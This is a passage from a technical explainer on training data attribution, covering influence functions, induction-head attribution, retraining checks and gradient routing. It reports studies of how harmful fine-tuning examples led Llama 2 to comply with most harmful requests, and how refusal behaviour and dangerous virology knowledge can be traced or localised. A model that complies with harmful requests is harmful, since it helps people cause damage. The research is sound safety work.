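| Two units of C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One unit of each | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The total is always 4, but A's part can be 6, 0 or 3. Choosing between these values requires an extra rule, such as using as few components as possible.

Overlap causes problems even when the components don't outnumber the dimensions. With only A and C, the only way to build the change is with two units of C. But measuring how far the change points along each component separately gives 6 for A and 4 for C. These add up to 10 instead of 4 because the calculation counts the components' shared direction twice.

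Rank-one subcomponents can overlap in the same way, and Bushnaq and colleagues allow more of them than a matrix has rows or columns. The split becomes ambiguous when two different combinations of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. Having more subcomponents than rows or columns doesn't guarantee this, because matrices with $m$ rows and $n$ columns have $mn$ weights and so form a space of $mn$ dimensions. For example, the column split and the sum-and-difference split from the first section add up to the same two-by-two matrix, so a decomposition containing all four subcomponents would be ambiguous.

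The small language model has far fewer available subcomponents (38,912) than weights (28 million), so an exact combination is less likely. A larger problem is that the subcomponents span at most 0.14 percent of the weight space's dimensions, and a training text can change the model in any of the others.

### Tracing induction heads to training texts

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses both ways of making influence specific. It mainly applies them to the induction head, an attention head that continues repetitions. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head raises the score of "B".

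To measure this ability, they repeat a random block of tokens and define $f$ as how much the head's output directly raises the scores of the tokens it should copy. They then restrict the gradients and curvature to the head's own matrices. The query and key matrices share one curvature block because the attention score depends on their product, while the value and output matrices each have their own. The final score is the sum over the three blocks. They use only the query and key matrices for heads that attend to the previous token, and define $f$ as the average attention to the previous position in random text.

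Chen and colleagues studied four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training texts from the period when the heads form, as a measure of induction rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The top 10 percent of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of the highest-ranked texts were repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

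This fits what an induction head does, but the test sequences are also repetitive, so repetitive texts might rank highly just because they resemble them. Retraining gives stronger evidence. Removing high-influence texts, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads during this period, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect.

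However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the texts. So it seems the model would have formed much the same heads without these texts, only later. Induction kept improving even when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the texts in the period. Influential texts were also spread evenly over training, although the heads appear quite suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability builds up steadily from ordinary data, and that the influential texts mainly speed this up.

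The method is also less specific to one head than its formula suggests. Different induction heads had strongly overlapping sets of influential texts, and texts chosen for one induction head influenced the others about ten times as much as they influenced heads of other kinds. The scores can be used to identify texts that favour induction, but not to explain why one head became an induction head and a neighbouring head did not.

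Chen and colleagues then asked a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential texts and write programs that generate similar ones. Adding the generated texts raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent at the end of the period. For the largest model, texts based on the 14-million-parameter model's ranking produced a gain of 9.8 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for texts based on its own ranking. If this holds more widely, researchers could save compute by calculating influence on a small model and using the results for a larger one. Chen and colleagues also ranked texts for models with one and seven billion parameters, but retraining those models would have taken too much compute.

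The restricted gradients leave out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so a text that improves the earlier head also helps the induction head. The score misses this second effect because it covers only changes to the induction head's own matrices. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole chain of heads but found that this made it hard to tell which head a text had affected. Attribution graphs involve the same choice between direct and total effects.

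### Behaviours without a known component

Chen and colleagues' method requires knowing in advance which head to study and how to test it. For a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, there may be no such head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) therefore uses a simple formula to stand in for the behaviour and traces that formula to fine-tuning examples.

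The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the log probability of the reply "I can't" from 75 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they then trained the model for one step on that example and measured how the strength of the features' responses and the model's likelihood of refusing changed on a separate set of prompts. From these changes they calculated how each coefficient of the formula would shift. This method doesn't require inverse curvature, but it describes only one step from the starting model, not the result of a full training run.

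Individual examples often affected unrelated features. Fine-tuning without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on the full set.

The formula is a weak description of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9 percent compared with 50 percent. An example's effect on a coefficient may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the mechanism behind refusal. The retraining result is more useful because it doesn't depend on how well the formula describes the model.

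### Influence without inverting the curvature

Another group of methods replaces the single lowest point with many sets of weights near the trained ones. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a chosen part of the network, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the following version for a token $y$ after a context $x$:

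$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is how much the average loss rises when only the weights of component $C$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance is taken over randomly sampled weights, with low-loss weights more likely to be drawn. If changes to a head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, the susceptibility is negative. Weighting the token more heavily would then leave the head less room to vary.

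*Structural Inference* had already reported a pattern in these values, for the 16 attention heads of a language model with three million parameters, that links repeated sequences in the text to the induction heads. Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which the tokens most strongly tied to this pattern counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four models for each weight. At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made them form earlier. Normal training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of 4 often produced three.

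Wang and Murfet prevented induction heads from forming, whereas Chen and colleagues only delayed them, but Wang and Murfet's intervention was broader. Chen and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the texts, and only for part of training, while Wang and Murfet suppressed the relevant tokens wherever they appeared. Both results make sense if induction heads come from a kind of pattern that is common in ordinary text. Removing the best examples of it would then slow learning, and only removing nearly all of them would prevent it.

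In another experiment, small transformers were trained to recognise correctly nested brackets, but the data also fitted a simpler rule that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree on sequences such as "))((", which only the nesting rule rejects. Models trained on the original data classified such sequences correctly 31 percent of the time on average. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design additional training sequences that should favour one rule or the other. Across 100 models per dataset, the average fell to 0.4 percent with one set of additions and rose to 49.7 percent with the other.

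However, the additions that favoured nesting worked by making the nesting rule easier to maintain, not by hindering the counting rule as predicted. A successful intervention on the data therefore doesn't prove that the estimate behind it was right.

### Weighting the evidence from different parameters

Restricting the gradients to one component gives it a weight of 1 and every other component a weight of 0. Li and colleagues choose weights between these extremes automatically. They divide a model's parameters into groups, such as layers or individual matrices, and give each group $j$ a weight $w_j \ge 0$. In the simplest version, the score for a training example $z$ and a model output $q$ is

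$$\sum_j w_j\; \nabla_j L(q)^\top\, \nabla_j L(z),$$

where $\nabla_j$ is the gradient for the parameters in group $j$. More elaborate versions include an approximation of the inverse curvature. With weights in the earlier two-component example, the influence would be $6w_A - 2w_B$.

They first checked whether some groups of parameters give better evidence than others. After fine-tuning an image generator, they divided its trainable parameters into 128 groups and ranked the training images using the gradients of one group at a time. Rankings from groups in two of the later blocks predicted the effects of changing the training data much better than the rest. Within attention, the output matrices gave better predictions than the query, key and value matrices.

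They also trained a generator on 600 images, divided evenly between ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, and generated new images that combined them. Gradients from earlier layers were best for finding source images with the same style, while those from particular attention matrices were best for finding source images with the same background.

Nobody knows the correct ranking of training examples, so Li and colleagues learn the weights from an imperfect one. They take the examples that an existing method ranks highest, adjust the weights to widen the gap between those examples' scores and the rest, and update the list as the weights change. This improved attribution accuracy for image classifiers, language models and image generators. But the weights may reinforce the original method's mistakes, because the results are never checked against a correct ranking during learning.

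A large weight means a group's gradients help find the sources of an output, but it doesn't show which examples formed that group. A component could be essential to a behaviour and still have a low weight, for instance if nearly every training text changes it in the same way.

### Following the whole training run

Influence functions start from the finished model. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, instead divide a prediction among all the steps that produced it. The final prediction is the untrained model's prediction plus the change made by each training step. Averaging the prediction's gradient along a step and multiplying by the change in the weights gives that step's contribution exactly, by the same reasoning as for integrated gradients. Each step is in turn a sum of contributions from training examples:

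$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{start}}(x) - \sum_{\text{steps } s}\; \sum_{\text{examples } k}\; \sum_{\text{weights } i} \bar{\nabla}_i f_s(x)\; u_{s,k,i} \;-\; \text{weight decay}$$

Here $\bar{\nabla}_i f_s(x)$ is the averaged gradient for weight $i$ during step $s$, and $u_{s,k,i}$ is the part of that step due to example $k$. It includes the example's current gradient and what remains of its earlier ones through momentum (the optimiser's running average of past gradients). Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, has its own term because no example causes it.

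Summing over all training steps and the weights in one layer shows how much each example contributed through that layer. Summing over all examples instead of steps shows when each layer did most of its learning.

In practice, the average along a step uses a limited number of points. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification by two small image classifiers and a small transformer for modular addition. With 10 points, it matched 74.8 percent of the transformer's answers. Eichin and colleagues also used the scores to choose which weights of an image classifier to keep. With 70 to 99 percent of its weights removed and no retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by a standard method that retrains during pruning, and its outputs were closer to those of the original classifier.

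For a model with a million weights, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, the full table would contain 100 trillion scores for each output number. Eichin and colleagues therefore add up scores before storing them and, for larger models, use only some of the steps. In EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, they found that MLPs in the outer layers dominated early learning and that attention in the middle layers became relatively more influential later.

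The sum is exact for the training run that took place, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a given example. Suppose a text appears twice in a row and one step is enough to learn it. The first copy gets nearly all the credit, because the loss has almost no gradient left by the second step. But removing the first copy would change almost nothing, since the model would learn the same thing from the second.

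Dividing the scores among subcomponents would also take more work than dividing them among layers. Each weight belongs to only one layer, but many subcomponents of a matrix share the same weights, so the overlap problem returns.

In 2023, researchers recorded every training example's gradient for toy three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text. The records showed how much each example changed every weight outside the embedding tables, and took up 882 gigabytes. Texts containing the word "war" had made unusually large changes to one neuron. Removing this neuron changed many predictions to or from "war", a role the researchers had not been able to detect from its activations. The approach worked poorly for an early-layer neuron, where the recorded texts predicted almost none of the tokens affected by removing it.

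*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides a training run by the reason for each change instead of by training example. It splits the gradient into three parts according to how they reach the loss, then adds up each part's effect on a chosen feature over all training steps. This could help explain why a feature formed even if no single text was responsible.

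### Expressing gradients in terms of subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing training gradients in terms of subcomponents, which would link training to components more directly. A training step could strengthen or weaken known subcomponents, but it could also modify them or create something new that they don't cover.

The simplest part of this is easy to calculate. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix, the derivative of the loss with respect to a subcomponent's strength is

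$$U_c^\top G\, V_c = \sum_t \big(U_c^\top d_t\big)\big(V_c^\top x_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the matrix's input at position $t$ and $d_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. A negative value means that a plain training step on the text would strengthen the subcomponent. The second factor on the right is the subcomponent activation, so the whole expression is the gradient attribution from the subcomponent to the loss, without any stop-gradients and summed over positions.

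A text can't change the strength of a subcomponent that is inactive on it, which makes it hard to explain how a component formed. For example, the American price lists that shaped the hypothetical pound-sign component no longer activate it in the finished model, so their gradients would have no projection onto it. Detecting their influence would require gradients from earlier checkpoints, but a decomposition of the finished model may not describe the parts that existed then.

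Distinguishing modified subcomponents from new ones also requires a rule. If the read vectors of a matrix's subcomponents span the input space, any change to the matrix can be written as a change to the existing subcomponents' write vectors, so nothing would count as new. This can happen once there are as many subcomponents as columns, so the rule would have to specify how much a subcomponent may change before it counts as a different one.

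*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) explains that an optimiser's update combines the gradient with momentum, weight decay and a separate scale for each weight. In its single-task experiments, directions taken from the gradients matched features more closely than directions taken from the updates. Researchers could project the gradient to see what a text pushes the model to learn, or the update to see what changed in that step.

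Nobody appears to have carried out the proposal yet, and the October 2026 version of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues still lists it as future work. The closest existing methods learn new directions from the gradients instead of using the model's own subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one of them, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which learns directions in weight space so that only a few are needed to reconstruct each example's gradient.

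Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, did something similar with a four-billion-parameter language model. He fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples with LoRA, calculated each example's gradient, rescaled the gradients with EK-FAC and learned 500 directions, or atoms, from them. A few atoms were enough to approximate each gradient. The clearest atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic, correcting grammar or answering yes-or-no questions, rather than topics such as science or history.

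Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to zero. But only 43 of the 500 atoms came from examples whose original gradients had even a modest average cosine similarity, above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The atoms also describe only how fine-tuning changed a small set of added weights, so they can't show which existing components it changed.

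Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might be easier than following every training step. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference between the two sets of weights, and Cao and colleagues mention a similar use for their own decomposition method. This would show which mechanisms fine-tuning had changed, but linking each change to particular examples would still require training data attribution.

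## Checking training-data claims by retraining

An influence score predicts how removing certain training texts, or giving them more weight, would change a model's behaviour or one of its components. To check the prediction, researchers have to retrain the model with those texts removed or reweighted and see whether the behaviour or component changes as predicted.

Suppose an influence calculation identifies 500 American price lists as the texts that caused the pound-sign component not to respond to dollar signs. If that is right, a model trained without them should have a component that responds to both signs. Interpreting the result requires two comparison models. One is trained without 500 randomly chosen texts, because removing any 500 texts changes a model slightly. The other is trained on all the texts with a different random seed, because changing the seed also changes the model.

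*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test for GPT-2. Some runs leave out the highest-scoring text blocks, and others leave out random ones.

Removal tests take a lot of compute because each behaviour has its own list of influential texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining a model from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, for each of four attribution methods. With only four test texts, that makes 48 training runs.

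### The linear datamodeling score

A different test reuses the same retrained models for every behaviour. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict which models show a behaviour most strongly. The result is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \big[f(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

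Here $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of text $i$, $S_j$ is one of $M$ subsets, and $f(S_j)$ is the strength of the behaviour after training on that subset. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if the scores are guesses.

Suppose four texts A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2 for the prediction "pounds", and a researcher trains three models on two texts each:

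| Texts kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured score of "pounds" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. With $d_j$ for these differences,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{24} = 0.5.$$

Only the order matters, so the sums don't have to be on the same scale as the measured values. Three models are far too few for a real test, because half of all possible orders would score 0.5 or more. Published evaluations typically use a hundred or more subsets.

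The LDS also assumes that the effects of texts add up, which isn't always true. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of texts, where the behaviour appears only if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Training on groups 1 and 3 produces the behaviour, as does training on 2 and 4, but training on 1 and 2 or on 3 and 4 doesn't. Adding up one score per group can't reproduce this, because the two successful pairs contain the same four groups as the two unsuccessful pairs and so must have the same total score.

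### Randomness between training runs

In the example with three models, the values 1.1 and 1.4 determined two of the ranks. If retraining on the same two texts with another seed can change the result by 0.3, their order is partly due to chance. Researchers usually address this by training several models on each subset and averaging their results.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained models on random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, which took 8,000 runs for GPT-2 alone. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The median ratio was 0.19 for BERT (an older language model), 0.39 for GPT-2 and 3.43 for a small image classifier. For a typical test image, the random seed therefore mattered more than which half of the data the classifier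 had seen.

Noise lowers the score of even a perfect method. If $\lambda$ is the noise ratio and $R$ the number of runs per subset, then

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

This formula is for the ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. It puts the following limits on a perfect method:

| Runs per subset | Image classifier | GPT-2 |
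|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Vary and colleagues propose estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it. This matched the accuracy of the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer runs.

A single text affects a model much less than half the dataset does, so noise is a greater problem. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply when the subsets differed by only one example. A claim that one particular text produced a component is therefore very hard to confirm, even by retraining.

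### Where the influence formula breaks down

Noise limits any attribution method, but influence functions have the further problem that their formula assumes training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, which rarely happens with neural networks.

Take one direction in weight space in which a text's loss gradient is −1, and suppose training runs for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1. Extra weight on the text pushes the model along this direction at every step, while the curvature pulls it back. Bae, Lin and colleagues derive how far the model moves by the end. For curvature $\sigma$, step size $\eta$ and $K$ steps, the shift per unit of extra weight is

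$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

| Curvature | Influence formula | Shift after 100 steps | Influence formula with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

The influence formula is accurate where the curvature is high, because the weights have had time to settle. Where the loss is almost flat, the formula predicts where the weights would end up after unlimited training, which here is about ten times as far as they actually move. Where the curvature is negative, it predicts movement in the wrong direction.

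The last column shows damping, a common fix that adds a small constant to the curvature before dividing. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the version used in practice, which also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation without negative curvature. Damping was introduced to make the matrix invertible, but the table shows that it also roughly corrects for training that stopped early. The best constant here is about $1/(\eta K)$, or 0.1.

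The order of the training texts matters too. In the same simplified picture, a shift caused by an early text is multiplied by $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ over $K$ further steps on other data. After 100 such steps, 90 percent of the shift remains if the curvature is 0.01, but only 0.005 percent if it is 1. The influence formula uses only the finished model, so it gives a text the same score whether it came first or last in training.

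### What influence functions do approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining without one example into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence formula describes changes near the finished model. A network can have many good solutions, and a new run may reach a different one.
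- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones.
- The finished model has not fully converged, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, not from the missing example.
- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as linear.
- Software only approximately solves the equations that contain the inverse curvature.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in all the experiments, including a language modelling task. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

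They concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. Starting from the trained weights $\hat\theta$, suppose we look for new weights that make the model worse on one text $z$ but otherwise change it as little as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}L(z, \theta)$$

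$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training text $i$ has moved from the original one. For a language model with the usual loss, it is the KL divergence. The middle term keeps the weights close to the old ones, and the last term favours a higher loss on $z$. Bae, Ng and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. Influence estimates matched it well on a wide variety of tasks.

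This approximation is useful for finding mislabelled examples or texts that a finished model relies on, but much less useful for explaining why a component formed. It describes only small adjustments to the finished model, in which the pound-sign component already exists. Without the American price lists, a general currency component might have formed early in training, and other components might have developed around it.

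### Results for language models

Early results for gradient-based methods were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the mixture, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7 percent of Llama's harmful answers and 21 percent of Mistral's. A simpler method, comparing the models' internal activations on the texts, did so at least 96 percent of the time.

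Harmful texts resemble harmful answers, so finding them by similarity does not show that they caused anything. The same experiments provide separate evidence that they did, because Llama complied with 90 percent of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with less than 1 percent after training only on harmless examples. The influence methods therefore failed to find a group of texts that changed the model. However, each harmful example may have had little effect on its own, since the model could learn the same thing from the others. The study also used quick approximations of the curvature, or none at all, so it doesn't show how well more accurate approximations would have worked.

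More accurate methods, called unrolling, follow the training run instead of relying only on its end point. In principle, they work backwards through every training step to find how a small change in the weight given to a text would have affected the final model. Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact version for a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

"Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation" introduces SOURCE, an approximation that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It takes as much computation as running influence functions once for every saved checkpoint, and the paper used six checkpoints. On models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted retraining results better than influence functions in almost every test. It was especially helpful when training stopped early or had two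 stages with different data.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. They also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, which removes the noise between runs, so MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out. When they removed 1 percent of the data at random, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. Part of this gap arises because the test scores predictions about a single model, while the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over many runs.

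MAGIC has to go back through the whole training run for each test example, which costs three to five times as much as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost by measuring combinations of test examples and estimating the individual results. The savings come at a price, as the last three rows of the table show:

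| Method | Fine-tuned model | Data removed | LDS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 50% | 0.46 | Ten trained models, with their scores averaged |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B with LoRA | 1% | 0.97 | One backward pass through training per test example |
| MAGIC | GPT-2 type, 92 million | 1% | 0.995 | 500 passes for 500 test examples |
| Combined measurements | Same model | 1% | 0.55 | 100 passes for 500 test examples |
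| Combined measurements | Same model | 1% | 0.39 | 50 passes for 500 test examples |

The EK-FAC score, from Vary and colleagues, isn't directly comparable with the others because it concerns the average of several runs and a much larger change to the data.

All the language model scores in the table are for fine-tuning. The image classifiers were trained from scratch, but nobody has shown comparable accuracy for pretraining a large language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues computed influence estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), but retraining such a model hundreds of times to check those estimates would be far too expensive.

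MAGIC has two further limits that matter for components. It works only if small changes to the data affect training smoothly, and early in training they often don't. Researchers can train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out every text the model saw before that. The estimates also become less accurate as researchers remove more data. For the image classifier of Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, the LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1 percent of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5 percent. Removing every text of a certain kind may be an even larger change.

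Because retraining takes so much compute, many evaluations use practical tasks instead. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses fact tracing, which tests whether a method ranks the documents that support a fact above other documents. The 2025 benchmark DATE-LM includes tasks such as selecting training data and filtering out toxic texts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining data.

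An attribution method's success on practical tasks is weak evidence that it ranks training texts by their actual effect on the model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared methods based on gradients, internal activations and the wording of texts. Earlier work had found that these kinds of method performed similarly on practical tasks, but their full rankings of the training data agreed little. A list of "the most influential texts" may therefore depend heavily on which method produced it.

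### Finding the same component in a retrained model

The LDS is easy to apply to a behaviour such as predicting "pounds", because every retrained model gives that word a score. It is harder to apply to a component, because retraining produces different weights and decomposing them produces a new list of subcomponents. Subcomponent 316 in one list has no connection with subcomponent 316 in the other, so researchers have to decide which new component, if any, corresponds to the old one.

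Even without retraining, this is difficult. Matched read and write vectors from separate decompositions of the small language model had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues found 0.13 for untrained subcomponents, so the matches aren't just the result of choosing the best of many candidates. But a whole subcomponent matches only if both of its vectors do, and the average similarity for whole subcomponents was just 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised it only to 0.32.

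Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations were much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, averaged 0.44, so the low similarity is not specific to parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one.

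Differences between repeated decompositions may be acceptable when explaining a finished model, but they are a serious problem for a retraining test. If a component disappears after someone removes 500 texts and retrains, the cause might be the missing texts, the new training run or the new decomposition. To tell these apart, researchers need to repeat the decomposition on the original model and decompose models retrained on the full data.

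If two models started from different random weights, it is better to match their components by what they do, for example by comparing their causal importances on the same texts. Comparing vectors works poorly because the same information can lie along unrelated directions in the two residual streams, so components that do the same thing may have a cosine similarity near zero.

In the currency example, the researcher would first find the component in each model that is most reliably important on pound signs, then test it on dollar signs. Suppose this component responds to 3 percent of dollar signs in models trained on all the data, 4 percent in models trained without 500 random texts, and 80 percent in models trained without the price lists. If each figure is an average over several runs that vary little, this is good evidence for the claim, even if the components' vectors look nothing alike.

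Wang and Murfet could avoid the matching problem when they changed the training data for induction heads, because any head can be tested for induction. Most components have no such standard test. Keeping the starting weights and data order fixed, as MAGIC does, should make matching easier when the data change is small, but the result then applies to only one training run.

Attribution scores restricted to one component need their own check, because a good LDS for the whole model doesn't guarantee good scores for each component. In the image generator that Li and colleagues studied, some parts gave more accurate scores than others, and the most accurate parts were largely the same across datasets and attribution methods.

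### A checklist for claims about components

When someone claims that certain examples produced a component, these questions help to judge the evidence:

1. Did the researchers remove or reweight the examples and retrain, starting from a point before the component formed?
2. Did removing the same number of random examples have a clearly smaller effect? What about examples chosen only because their wording was similar?
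3. Is the effect larger than the differences between several runs on the same data? If the researchers fixed all the randomness, do they limit the claim to that one model?
4. How did they identify the component in the retrained models, and how reliably does the same procedure find it in models trained on the full data?
5. Did the component change permanently, or did it only form later?
6. If the claim rests on influence scores alone, has anyone tested the method by retraining a model of similar size, at the same stage of training and with a similar amount of data removed?

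## Stopping gradients during training to assign data to chosen parameters

Researchers estimate influence after training, and checking the estimates takes many more training runs. Developers can instead choose in advance which weights certain texts can directly change. During training, they stop the gradients from those texts everywhere except in a chosen region of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) developed a general version of this method in *Gradient Routing*, partly so that a developer could later remove a dangerous ability by deleting the region that holds it.

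Stop-gradients in an attribution graph leave the model's weights alone. In gradient routing, they control where the model stores what it learns.

### The masked update

Gradient routing has five steps:

1. Label some of the training data, such as texts about virology.
2. Choose a region, such as a few neurons in each of several layers, and define a gradient mask for each label.
3. Run the forward pass as usual, with every part of the network active.
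4. In the backward pass, multiply the gradients by the mask for that text's label.
5. After training, ablate the region and measure how much worse the model predicts labelled texts and other texts.

For a weight matrix $W$, a step size $\eta$ and a text of class $k$, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\big(M_k \odot \nabla_W L\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Suppose $W$ feeds two neurons, and only the second, in the bottom row, belongs to the region. Ordinary texts may change both rows, while virology texts may change only the bottom one:

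$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{virology}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the step size is 0.1 and a text of either class has the gradient

$$\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

the weights change by

$$\text{ordinary: } \begin{pmatrix} -0.04 & 0.02 \\ 0.06 & -0.08 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{virology: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.06 & -0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

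Cloud and colleagues put their masks on activations instead of weights, which takes one line of code per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * detach(act)    # same values, masked gradient
```

This version is less strict because the matrix that takes input from the masked neurons comes after the mask, so virology texts can still change it. The mask also blocks gradients on their way to earlier layers, which disrupts learning there.

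### Early experiments

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient flow through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, this dimension was most closely aligned with the output vector for "California". The vectors for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the team had not routed gradients for those tokens. Adding a number to this dimension made the model write about California.

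They also trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the data. When some of these stories had no label, routing the labelled ones to a region of extra neurons and then deleting it removed more than training from scratch without the labelled stories. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had a negligible effect. However, the routed model did worse on other stories, and its performance fell further as more data was routed.

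The largest model had 0.7 billion parameters, and the routing applied to just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. The increase was larger on virology only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps. They then tried to restore its virology knowledge with two virology texts, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the loss measurement gave almost the same result, so the region held more than knowledge of those words.

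### Selective gradient masking

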